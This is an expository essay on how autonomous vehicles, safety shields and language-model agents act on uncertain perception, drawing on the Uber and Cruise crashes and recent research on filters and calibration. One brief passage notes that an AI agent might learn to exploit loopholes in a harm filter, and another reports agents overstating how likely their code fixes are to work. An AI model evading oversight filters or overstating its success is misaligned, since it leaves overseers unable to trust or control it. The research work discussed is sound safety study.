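Software can work out where an object is going even when it is unsure what the object is. Herzberg's positions showed her moving steadily across the road, whichever label was right. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. This separates what the sensors observed from what the software inferred, a distinction that also applies to the containers in Kabul, where people made the inference.

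The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began, and she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the software planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

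The rule made no distinction between fast and slow impacts. If the car had braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared for the last 1.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. This calculation leaves out the time brakes take to build up force, so the real speed would have been somewhat higher.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

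### A person beneath the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped for a fraction of a second, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

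After an impact, the taxi's software estimated which side of the car had been hit, based on the last tracked position of the other object. But the pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The lidar detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a milder response than a frontal one. Instead of making an emergency stop, the taxi tried to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error made the software reject the spot as a stopping place.

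The software had also lost track of what the object was, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after the collision. Cruise had programmed the car to treat anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person. This default resembles the law of war's doubt rule. It worked as intended in classifying the person, but it did not protect against a mistake about where she was.

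*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes the software as acting as if it had forgotten the pedestrian. A camera had recorded the first car hitting her, and the software had tracked her intermittently until 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. Her legs stayed visible to a side camera while the taxi dragged her. The taxi stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

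People had some of the missing information. Remote operators in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. According to interview notes, one said that "you could see and hear the bumps". A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. Neither report reached the company's leaders that night, and the communications team drafted a statement saying that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact.

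### When pulling over is the wrong default

A self-driving car that cannot continue its trip should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that, despite the name, the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Pulling over is a sensible default if the car has a fault or has scraped another vehicle, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. But pulling over is extremely dangerous if someone is under the car.

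Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that a person is under the car, that moving would do that person 100 units of harm, and that staying in the lane would do 1 unit of harm. The expected harm is then 2 units for moving and 1 for staying. Moving is better only if the chance is below 1%. If the software concludes that the collision was on the side and discards the remaining uncertainty, it treats the chance as zero and moves the car.

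The car could also stay still while a remote operator checks whether anyone is there. Suppose the delay counts as a loss of 0.2 and the operator is always right. The car then pulls over if nobody is there and stays put otherwise.

| Chance that someone is under the car (illustrative) | Pull over | Stay in the lane | Hold still and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
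| 2% | 2 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 17% | 17 | 1 | 0.37 |

The last row shows how much one clue can change the estimate. About two seconds after the taxi began to pull over, its left front wheel started to spin because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's movement. If a spinning wheel is ten times as likely when someone is trapped as when no one is, Bayes' rule raises a 2% chance that someone is trapped to 17%.

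The check is less useful if operators make mistakes. If they miss half the people under cars, the expected loss with the check rises to 1.21 when there is a 2% chance that someone is under the car, and the car should stay in the lane until someone arrives to look underneath.

A rule that the car must always stay where it stops would also depend on a belief about the scene. If the stopped car is blocking an ambulance, and this raises the harm of staying from 1 to 10, then pulling over is better than staying when there is a 2% chance that a person is present, though a quick check is still better than either. Cruise's cars had previously obstructed emergency responders in San Francisco.

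The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians when Cruise recalled its software in November 2023. Cruise said the software would try to pull the car over after some collisions when it should have stayed still. The update corrects the default for such crashes, but the software still has to detect which kind of crash has occurred.

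### Asking whether a doubt would change the plan

A self-driving car cannot stop to resolve every doubt, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, propose a way to choose which doubts deserve attention. Their car drives with fast onboard software and consults a slower, more capable AI model over the internet when the answer is likely to improve the route enough to justify the cost and the delay.

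The onboard detector gives each object's position and size as a range of possibilities rather than a single box. The planner first plots a cautious route, treating each object as larger than it appears so that the enlarged box covers its true position with a chosen probability. It then generates many plausible versions of the scene, plans the best route for each, and compares the costs:

expected planning gain = average of (cost of cautious route − cost of route in plausible scene) ÷ cost of cautious route

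The planner penalizes control effort, jerky movements and departures from the intended path, and it rejects any route that would hit a known object.

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a box lies near the edge of the lane and the cautious route around it has a penalty of 10. There is an even chance that the box is far enough to the side for the car to drive straight past, which would cut the penalty by 40%, to 6. The expected planning gain is half of that, or 20%. If the box is on the far pavement, its exact position doesn't affect the route's penalty, so the gain is zero and the car sends no query, however uncertain the detection is.

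In a driving simulator, the method made half as many unnecessary requests to the larger model as a car that consulted it at fixed intervals. It also raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6% and shortened trips among moving obstacles by up to 26.2%. Chen and colleagues assume that any answer from the larger model that arrives in time is more accurate than the car's own perception.

They describe their measure as an approximation of the value of information, but it records a gain only when the car learns that a scene is easier than it assumed. When the car learns of a danger it had missed, the best route has a higher cost than the one it planned, and the formula records a loss. Suppose the car plans a route with a cost of 10 and overlooks a person on it. Going around the person would have a cost of 15, and hitting them would have a cost of 100. Learning about the person reduces the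 cost by 85, but the formula gives a gain of minus 50%.

The cautious starting route reduces this problem for objects the car has detected, because it allows for their being closer than they seem, but it does not protect a person the car has not detected. The Cruise taxi would have had little reason to ask for help, because its software had already placed the pedestrian beside the car. A planner meant to catch such mistakes must also consider scenes in which its perception has missed someone, and calculate what its current plan would do to them.

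### Dividing risk among road users

Planners also differ in whose risk they count. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) defines risk in the usual way, as potential harm to the automated vehicle, and proposes a planner that can switch to the perspective of any other road user. In the Cruise crash, moving to the kerb at under 8 mph posed almost no risk to the empty taxi but endangered the pedestrian trapped underneath it.

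Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that generates many possible paths and calculates every road user's risk, meaning expected harm, on each path. They use US crash data to estimate harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate depends on the masses and speeds of the road users, the angle and location of the impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. They deliberately leave out age and gender.

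The planner rejects any path whose risk exceeds a set maximum, unless no other path is available. It then scores the remaining paths by comfort, progress and risk. The risk score combines the average risk, the differences in risk between people, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It also gives less weight to risk to people who caused it, for example by breaking traffic rules.

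An example with invented figures shows the effect of the term for differences in risk. Passing close to a cyclist gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.001 and the cyclist a risk of 0.009, an average of 0.005. Passing wide, near oncoming traffic, gives each a risk of 0.006. A planner that minimises only the average passes close. If the planner also gives the difference between the two risks more than an eighth of the weight it gives the average, it passes wide, which lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the total.

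Geisslinger and colleagues analysed their principles in 2,000 traffic scenarios. They report that a planner that puts its own passengers first can put vulnerable road users at higher risk. They released their code so that others can test different weights.

The planner's discount for responsibility is its most questionable part. The planner works out which areas each person could reach physically and lawfully. It may hold people responsible for collisions outside those areas and give less weight to harming them. The discount is meant to discourage people from stepping in front of cars on the assumption that the cars will stop. But a pedestrian knocked into the lane by another driver could also land outside the area she could have reached lawfully, and the planner might then discount harm to her for something she did not do. A child who runs into the road breaks a rule without understanding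 the risk. Koopman's account and the NTSB's report both describe pedestrians who were crossing unlawfully, so the discount would have applied to the kind of people most in need of protection.

The planner also calculates risks only for road users it has detected, and its collision probabilities account for uncertainty about where those people will go next. Someone it has missed has no risk score, so no choice of weights can make the distribution of risk fair to them.

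### When a detector misses some people more often

Some people are more likely than others to be left out of a car's estimate of harm because its detectors miss them. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, tested eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 street images and found that the share of children missed was about 20 percentage points higher than the share of adults. These research detectors used only camera images. Commercial driverless taxis usually add lidar or radar, which may narrow the gap, but the result is a reason to measure it in those cars too.

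Testing a system's average calibration will not reveal the problem. Suppose a car passes many places where a parked van could hide someone, and each place has a 20% chance of having someone there. At nine places in ten, that person would be an adult, and at the tenth, near a school, a child. The detector misses 25% of adults and 45% of children, or 27% of people overall. The software uses the 27% figure to calculate the chance that someone is there when the camera shows nobody.

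| Place (illustrative) | Miss rate | Chance the software gives after a blank image | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible adult | 25% | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Possible child | 45% | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| All places | 27% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The software's figure is exactly right across all the places together, but near the school it understates the danger by more than a third. This can lead the car to make the wrong choice. Suppose it has to pass close to one of two vans, and the software gives a 6.3% chance of a child behind the first and an 8% chance of an adult behind the second. If hitting either would do equal harm, the car passes the first van, although the true chance of hitting someone there is higher. Because the error always runs in the same direction, it causes extra injuries among children over many trips.

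A car's camera is worse at detecting children than adults. The car cannot know the age of someone it has not detected, but it can assume a higher miss rate on streets near schools at the start and end of the school day. This is compatible with Geisslinger and colleagues' decision to ignore age when estimating harm, because the planner can still count an injury to a child and an injury to an adult equally.

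The Tempe crash involved a similar gap, for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's software could have had a good average score on a test that included mostly pedestrians at crosswalks, but that score would have been weak evidence of how it handled people crossing elsewhere. At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day along the stretch of road where Herzberg died, which had no sidewalk or crosswalk.

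### Safety records and ordinary caution

Overall crash rates have improved since these two cases. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence that the cars avoid common kinds of collision, though Waymo's own staff produced it.

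A fleet's driving record is weaker evidence about rare situations. Cruise described the October 2023 crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One injury in that distance is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000. If, for illustration, one such crash in 50 leaves a person under the car, a fleet with one pedestrian injury every five million miles would face that situation once in 250 million miles. Companies have to test it deliberately, on a track or in simulation, because ordinary driving will almost never show how the software responds.

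Uber's car in Tempe could have braked, and Cruise's taxi in San Francisco could have stayed where it was, without sacrificing anybody. Neither case involved the kind of dilemma that public debate about self-driving cars has often focused on, in which a car must choose whom to hit. A European Commission expert group, cited by Geisslinger and colleagues, treats such dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management, the routine choice of speeds and distances.

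A good practical argument supports this view. A car facing a true dilemma would need information about who is in each path and what each impact would do, yet be unable to stop. Usually, that information would have allowed it to slow down earlier. When Uber's sensors first detected Herzberg, the car was about 107 metres away. Braking at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, less than a third of the software's limit, would have stopped it in 98 metres. To brake, the software needed only to detect an unidentified object in the road ahead, without classifying it as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian.

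In San Francisco, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her after the other car threw her into the lane. It calculated that the taxi would have avoided her if it had begun braking just as she landed in front of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. A lower speed would have given the software more time, regardless of where it predicted she would end up.

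Slowing down also protects people the car has not detected. Slowing from 20 to 15 mph beside a parked van cuts the braking distance by 44%, whether the person who steps out is a child or an adult. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and the child had minor injuries. Federal regulators opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school street at drop-off time.

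Caution also has drawbacks. A car that accepts no risk will never move, which engineers call the freezing robot problem, and sudden braking can endanger the people behind. Of 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, although the NTSB does not report how many followed unexpected braking. Slowing down early and gently avoids much of this danger, but it makes journeys longer.

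Ordinary caution still leaves the moral question of who should bear a risk. Moving half a metre away from a cyclist may bring the car half a metre closer to oncoming traffic. Each move shifts only a tiny risk, but a fleet makes millions of these moves, and together they affect who gets hurt.

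## Safety filters built from measured perception errors

Slowing down helps a car avoid people it has not detected, but software also needs a rule for when its perception is too poor to justify acting at all. One approach is a shield, or safety filter, which checks each action another program proposes and blocks the action if it cannot keep the risk below a set limit. The ethical governor for armed robots worked this way, but it treated an identification as true once the robot was certain enough. Newer shields start from measured error rates, and some have a mathematical proof of how often they keep a system safe.

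### From counted errors to a range of beliefs

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) describe a shield for systems such as an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline. They assume that engineers know exactly how the aircraft moves and have a list of safe actions for each true position. The engineers don't know how often the camera software reports the wrong position, so they estimate this from images labelled with the true position.

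For each true position, the engineers count how often the software gives each possible report. They calculate a confidence interval, a range of error rates compatible with the count. If the software is wrong in 10 of 100 images, the 95% interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. If it is wrong in 1 of 10, the best estimate is still 10%, but the interval runs from 0.3% to 44.5%. Even with no errors in 100 images, the interval extends up to 3.6%.

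A system with 16 positions and 16 possible reports has 256 such rates. To be 95% sure that every interval contains its true rate, the engineers can divide the 5% chance of error among all 256 intervals, which makes each one wider.

While the system runs, the shield keeps track of every belief about the true state that fits both the intervals and the observations so far. Scarbro and Mangal's worked example has two abstract states, but its numbers could also describe the flood controller's camera. Suppose the chance that district A is empty is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The camera shows a blank image for 70% to 90% of empty districts, because it sometimes reports people who are not there, and for 20% to 40% of occupied ones. After a blank image, the lowest possible chance that A is empty comes from the least favourable value in each range:

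0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

The most favourable values give a 0.87 chance that A is empty, and the least favourable give 0.54. If the shield requires at least 0.6 in the worst case, it blocks the flooding of A. A controller who used the midpoint of each range would get 0.73 and flood A.

The shield repeats this update after every action and observation. The exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to calculate, so the shield uses a simpler set that contains it, defined by a lowest and highest probability for each state. The simpler set includes every belief that the intervals allow, but it may also include beliefs that the observations rule out, so the shield may block a safe action.

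If the true error rates lie within the intervals, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least:

(β × γ)^H

Here β is the minimum chance, under the worst belief, that an action is on the safe list for the true state. γ is the minimum chance that an action on that list keeps the system safe for one more step. With β at 0.95 and γ at 1, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 36%. Raising that to 95% would require a β of about 0.997.

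### Four tests and the cost of caution

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shields in simulation on four problems: following a runway's centreline, crossing a grid with obstacles, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and crossing a grid without crashing or running out of fuel. In all four, the uncertainty is about the machine's own position or condition, and none involves counting people.

Each run ended in failure, in safe completion, or with the system stuck because the shield had blocked every action. The table compares the interval method with a "single-estimate" shield, which also tracks probabilities but treats each measured error rate as exact. The full interval method was too slow for the pole and fuel problems, so those rows show a faster version that samples possible beliefs. The sampled version can miss the worst belief, so it has no guarantee.

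| Test | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Single-estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Runway | Full interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles | Single-estimate | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Obstacles | Full interval | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| Pole | Single-estimate | 1.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Pole | Sampled interval | 0.5% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Fuel | Single-estimate | 0% | 84% | 16% |
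| Fuel | Sampled interval | 0% | 100% | 0% |

These figures are for the setting at which each shield failed least often, with 200 runs per setting. In the obstacle test, the full interval shield cut failures by about two thirds but also more than halved safe completions. That trade is worthwhile only if a failure is at least 2.7 times as bad as getting stuck. The system got stuck so often because its sensor had only three possible readings for 50 states. In the pole test, a single reading nearly identified the state, so the choice of shield hardly mattered.

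The ranking changes if engineers choose the settings that let the most runs finish safely. The single-estimate shield then finished 63% of runway runs and 42% of obstacle runs, while the full interval shield finished 53% and 31%. In the fuel test, a simple shield that used only the latest reading finished 97% of runs safely and failed in 3%.

The failure rates in the table are probably slightly too low, because Scarbro and Mangal picked the best of nine thresholds for each shield after seeing the results. In the runway test, the full interval shield failed in 25.5% of runs with β at 0.90 and in 34% with the stricter value of 0.95, a difference that may be due to chance. The guarantee held at both settings, but the shield did much better than guaranteed. At 0.90, at least 12% of runs were guaranteed to avoid failure, and 74.5% did. At 0.95, the guaranteed minimum was 36%, and 66% did.

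### A margin from 99 cases

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a prediction without modelling how the errors arise. Suppose software estimates how many people are in a building, and engineers have 99 buildings where they know the true number. For each building, they subtract the estimate from the true number to get an error score. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 95th, say six. If the software estimates four people in a new building, they add six and report an upper limit of ten.

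If the new building comes from the same process as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the original scores. The true number is therefore at or below the upper limit with at least 95% probability.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the general rule. With n labelled cases and a permitted error rate α, the margin is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For 95% coverage, this requires at least 19 cases, because with 18 the position rounds up to 19 and there are only 18 scores. The guarantee holds however bad the software is, but bad software needs a wide margin, which can make a valid upper limit too high to be useful, such as 60 people for a house that holds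 four.

### Sets of possible states

For a system that chooses among a fixed list of states, conformal prediction gives a set of possible states instead of a margin around a number. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If an aircraft may be far to the left of the centreline or close to it, and steering right is safe in both positions, the shield allows steering right. If the set also includes a position far to the right, where only steering left is safe, the shield blocks every action.

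The test used 5,500 images from a simulated robot on a taxiway, with 15 possible combinations of position and heading. Requiring the sets to contain the true state more often made them larger. The robot then failed less often but got stuck more often.

Scarbro and Mangal later compared the conformal shield with their own on a version of the runway problem that used this simulated perception data. With 99.5% coverage, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. With 95% coverage, it never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. At the setting where it failed least, their full interval shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%.

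The failure rate at 95% coverage may be high partly because the guarantee applies to each reading, not to the whole run. If errors were independent, all 20 sets in a run would contain the true state only 36% of the time. The conformal shield also does not use earlier readings, and it gives an improbable state in the set as much weight as a probable one.

The 2025 paper proves an overall safety bound only for systems with perfect perception and leaves the proof for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, whereas a shielded aircraft spends more time in some positions than others. The interval method avoids this problem by measuring error rates separately for each position.

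### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

A decision-maker may also be unsure which theory of the world is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, members who are wrong can pull the average below the correct estimate. A safer bound is the highest estimate from any member whose theory is still plausible.

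An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the meaning of "plausible". A planner has three hypotheses about a building:

| Hypothesis (illustrative) | Probability given the evidence | Chance that a strike harms civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons store | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Office | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Shelter | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The chance of harm, averaged over the hypotheses, is 0.077. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the hypotheses by probability and keep one only if it has at least a set fraction of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. A fraction of 0.1 excludes the shelter hypothesis and gives a bound on harm of 0.10. A fraction of 0.04 keeps it and gives a bound of 0.90. On the same evidence, a filter with a limit of 0.2 would therefore allow the strike if the fraction were 0.1 and block it if the fraction were 0.04.

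They prove that the true hypothesis always stays on the list, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the fraction is smaller than δ times the probability assigned to that hypothesis before any evidence. For 90% assurance when that initial probability is 0.1, the fraction must be below 0.01. The planner can't check this condition without knowing which hypothesis is true. There is no guarantee if the true hypothesis had an initial probability of zero. A planner who considered only military uses for the building in Minab would have calculated a reassuring bound no matter how cautious the rule was.

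In the paper's experiment, a simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine "exploded" and the run ended. With a small fraction, the filter rejected almost every option, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With a large fraction, it rejected few options and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like simple averaging. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls such tests "toy settings" in which exact Bayesian calculation is possible.

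Bengio's group has since proposed a full system built on this idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using a "Scientist AI" to estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that training such a predictor is unlikely to give it dangerous hidden goals. The argument depends on assumptions about training and does not cover mistakes caused by missing data, so it would offer little protection against an outdated target record.

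The 2026 filter withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. The log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. With an illustrative limit of 0.5, the filter would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, an increase of 0.70 in log-odds. It would release one that raised the chance from 50% to 60%, an increase of 0.41. Such a filter would be most permissive where harm was already likely, as in a war. Both papers also treat harm as an event that either happens or does not, so the filter treats one death and a hundred deaths alike unless its designers define separate events for different numbers of victims.

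### An average over cases

A 95% guarantee from conformal prediction applies to the average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of case. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. A method that always covers the first group and never covers the second has 90% coverage overall. If the second group consists of buildings where displaced families are sheltering, the margin fails for every one of those buildings.

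Engineers can calibrate each group separately if they know the groups and have enough labelled cases from each. Angelopoulos and Bates note that, in general, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual case. Coverage also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 cases and a 95% target, about one calibration set in 20 gives true coverage below 91%.

The selection effect can also undermine the guarantee. Suppose the limits are right for 950 of 1,000 buildings and too low for the other 50. A planner who approves strikes only on the 100 buildings with the lowest limits might select all 50 of those, and half of the approved strikes would harm more people than their limits allowed.

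### Longer runs and changed conditions

A small risk per action adds up over many actions. In the exploding-machine experiment, even a filter given the true hypothesis allowed many explosions when its threshold permitted a 10% risk per choice. If every choice carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 choices would be 93%. A guarantee for 20 steps also does not cover the 21st, when an aircraft may be in a position from which every action is dangerous.

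The guarantees also assume that conditions resemble those in the data. Confidence intervals only account for having too few images, so a thousand daytime images can give a very narrow interval that is wrong at night. *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that conformal guarantees "collapse" when conditions change, and proposes a partial remedy in which the system measures a condition such as traffic density, generates synthetic data for the current value, and recalculates its margin. This helps only if the engineers have identified the condition that changed.

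A system's own behaviour can change how people around it move. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so data collected with cautious driving may not apply once the car speeds up. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) start with a wide margin and change the car's plan in stages. After each stage, they recalculate the margin from new data and add the largest change in the pedestrian's path that the next plan could cause. If the data support a margin of 1.2 metres and the new plan could move the pedestrian by up to 0.3 metres (illustrative figures), the car keeps a margin of 1.5 metres.

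This is one of the few test problems that involve a person. However, the method requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react, and it bounds only where a pedestrian the car has already detected might go. It does not bound how many others the sensors have missed.

An opponent can defeat a guarantee that holds under ordinary conditions. If a sensor misses 5% of vehicles because they are under trees, an enemy who learns this can park every vehicle under trees. Scarbro and Mangal tested their shields against the most harmful error rates they could find within the measured intervals. In the runway test, the full interval shield's lowest failure rate rose only from 25.5% to 27%, but the shield got stuck in 34.5% of runs instead of 21.5%. A real opponent could push the error rates outside the intervals, where the guarantee no longer applies. In a 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe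 a similar open problem, in which an AI agent might learn to find loopholes in the filter's harm estimates.

### When every action is blocked

When a shield blocks every action, the system still has to do something. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck aircraft could take another reading, go straight, stop, or alert a human operator, but they do not model what happens next. In their 2026 filter, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and they say that situations where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis. The Cruise taxi's attempt to pull over shows how dangerous a fallback can be when the system misunderstands the situation.

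The flood controller could face the same problem. Suppose a shield blocks any action with more than a 10% chance of harming someone. Flooding B would certainly harm three people, and even with the good camera there is a 17% chance that flooding A would harm eight. The shield blocks both, so the gate stays closed and the river floods the town. If the shield's model includes only the two districts, this outcome registers as harmless because the model leaves out the town.

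Some earlier shields compare each action with the safest one available, so at least one action is always allowed. Scarbro and colleagues rejected this approach because even the safest action may be very dangerous, which makes an overall guarantee impossible. For the flood controller, a comparison is still better than a fixed limit, as long as it includes the option of leaving the gate closed. A system could also use the fixed limit to decide when to call for help and the comparison to decide what to do if no help arrives in time.

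Even when a worst-case rule allows a choice, it can favour the option with better data over the one with less expected harm. Suppose engineers have tested the controller's camera on only three groups of people, and it missed one group. The best estimate of the miss rate is one third, which gives an expected harm in A of 1.5 people after a blank image. But the 95% interval for the miss rate extends to 0.906, which gives an expected harm of 3.01 people. A controller who minimises the worst case therefore floods B and harms the three people there, although flooding A would probably harm nobody. If the engineers had tested 27 more groups and the camera had missed 10 of the 30 in total, the best estimate would be the same, but the worst case would fall to 2.1 people and the controller would flood A.

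A shield can also shift harm to people its model leaves out. The runway test counts an aircraft as stuck, not failed, if it stops because the shield has blocked every action. Stopping could be the most dangerous choice if another aircraft is about to land on the same runway, but the test cannot detect this because it models only one aircraft.

Adding people or vehicles to the model makes the calculation much larger. Scarbro and Mangal's full interval shield could handle the obstacle problem, which has 50 states, but was impractical for the pole problem, which has 82. A model of ten districts that could each hold zero to eight people would have about 3.5 billion states if it tracked every combination.

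## Language-model agents acting on an uncertain picture of who is affected

A safety filter can start from a camera's measured error rates, but a language-model agent often has no such figures. In this kind of agent, a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, chooses a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as search, email or control software. The agent's information about whom an action would affect comes from documents, messages, tool outputs and images. At each step, the agent or another program condenses this information into a few words, and the next step may have only that summary to work from.

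### From an inspector's note to a power cut

Suppose an electricity company asks an agent to cut the power to a damaged building that the company's records list as vacant. The wiring is a fire hazard, so leaving the power on is also risky.

| Step (illustrative) | Information available | What the next step receives | Doubt lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | No answer at five flats, no access to the basement flat | "Probably empty", with details and a date eight months ago | None |
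| Property database | The inspector's note | "Status: vacant" | "Probably", the basement flat and the date |
| Image description | A photo of the front of the building | "Boarded-up building, no people visible" | The photo does not show the basement |
| Agent's summary | The status, the image description and a neighbour's email about a light in the basement | "Vacant, confirmed by records and photo" | The email |
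| Approval request | The agent's summary | "Cut power to vacant building?" | Any sign that there was a doubt |

The database loses the most detail because its status field allows only "occupied" or "vacant". The agent can recover that detail only by opening the inspector's original note. The agent's summary then leaves out the one message that contradicts the record. The agent also treats the photo as confirmation, although an occupied basement flat would look the same from the street.

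Much of this loss is avoidable. The database could store "probably vacant, basement not checked" with the inspection date, and the agent could copy that wording into the approval request.

Translation can lose doubt in the same way, because a fluent sentence doesn't show that another reading was possible. In the Associated Press investigation *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported that the Israeli military relied heavily on AI transcription and translation. An intelligence officer told them he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, describes one case in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, crediting the AP investigation. She says software confused the Arabic for "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list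 before someone caught the error.

The Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, a reprint of the investigation, reports that the military said an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated call used to identify a target. But listening to the original audio takes an extra step, and a reviewer who reads only the Hebrew translation cannot tell that the Arabic word was ambiguous.

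### Agents' confidence in their own work

An agent could report its doubts as a probability, but agents often overestimate how well they have done. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent wrote each fix, and a second agent built on the same model read it and estimated the chance that it worked. The second agent could inspect the code but not run the tests.

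| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These models date from around the end of 2025, so the exact gaps may not apply to newer ones. Lowering every estimate would correct the average but would not show which fixes had failed, because the estimates for working and failed fixes were nearly the same.

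Asking the second agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed fixes that agents rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. But the GPT model's confidence fell almost equally for good and bad fixes, and a simple statistical correction of its original estimates gave better calibration. The other two models' confidence fell more for bad fixes, although these differences could be due to chance.

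A second opinion from another model was also weak evidence. When the three models estimated their chances of success before starting a task, they agreed in 87% of cases on whether it would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Three agents that all judge the building vacant may likewise have made the same mistake.

The power cut poses a problem that programming tests do not. The command to disconnect the building works whether or not anyone lives there, so an agent could be 99% sure it will complete the task, and be right, without knowing whether anyone is in the basement. The company would need a separate estimate of the chance that someone is inside.

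### Carrying doubt from step to step

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes two methods meant to track uncertainty over a whole series of steps. SAUP measures uncertainty at each step and weights it by the situation. UProp separates uncertainty that arises in the current step from uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. In the power example, doubt about which switch controls the building is new, while doubt about who lives there is inherited from the database.

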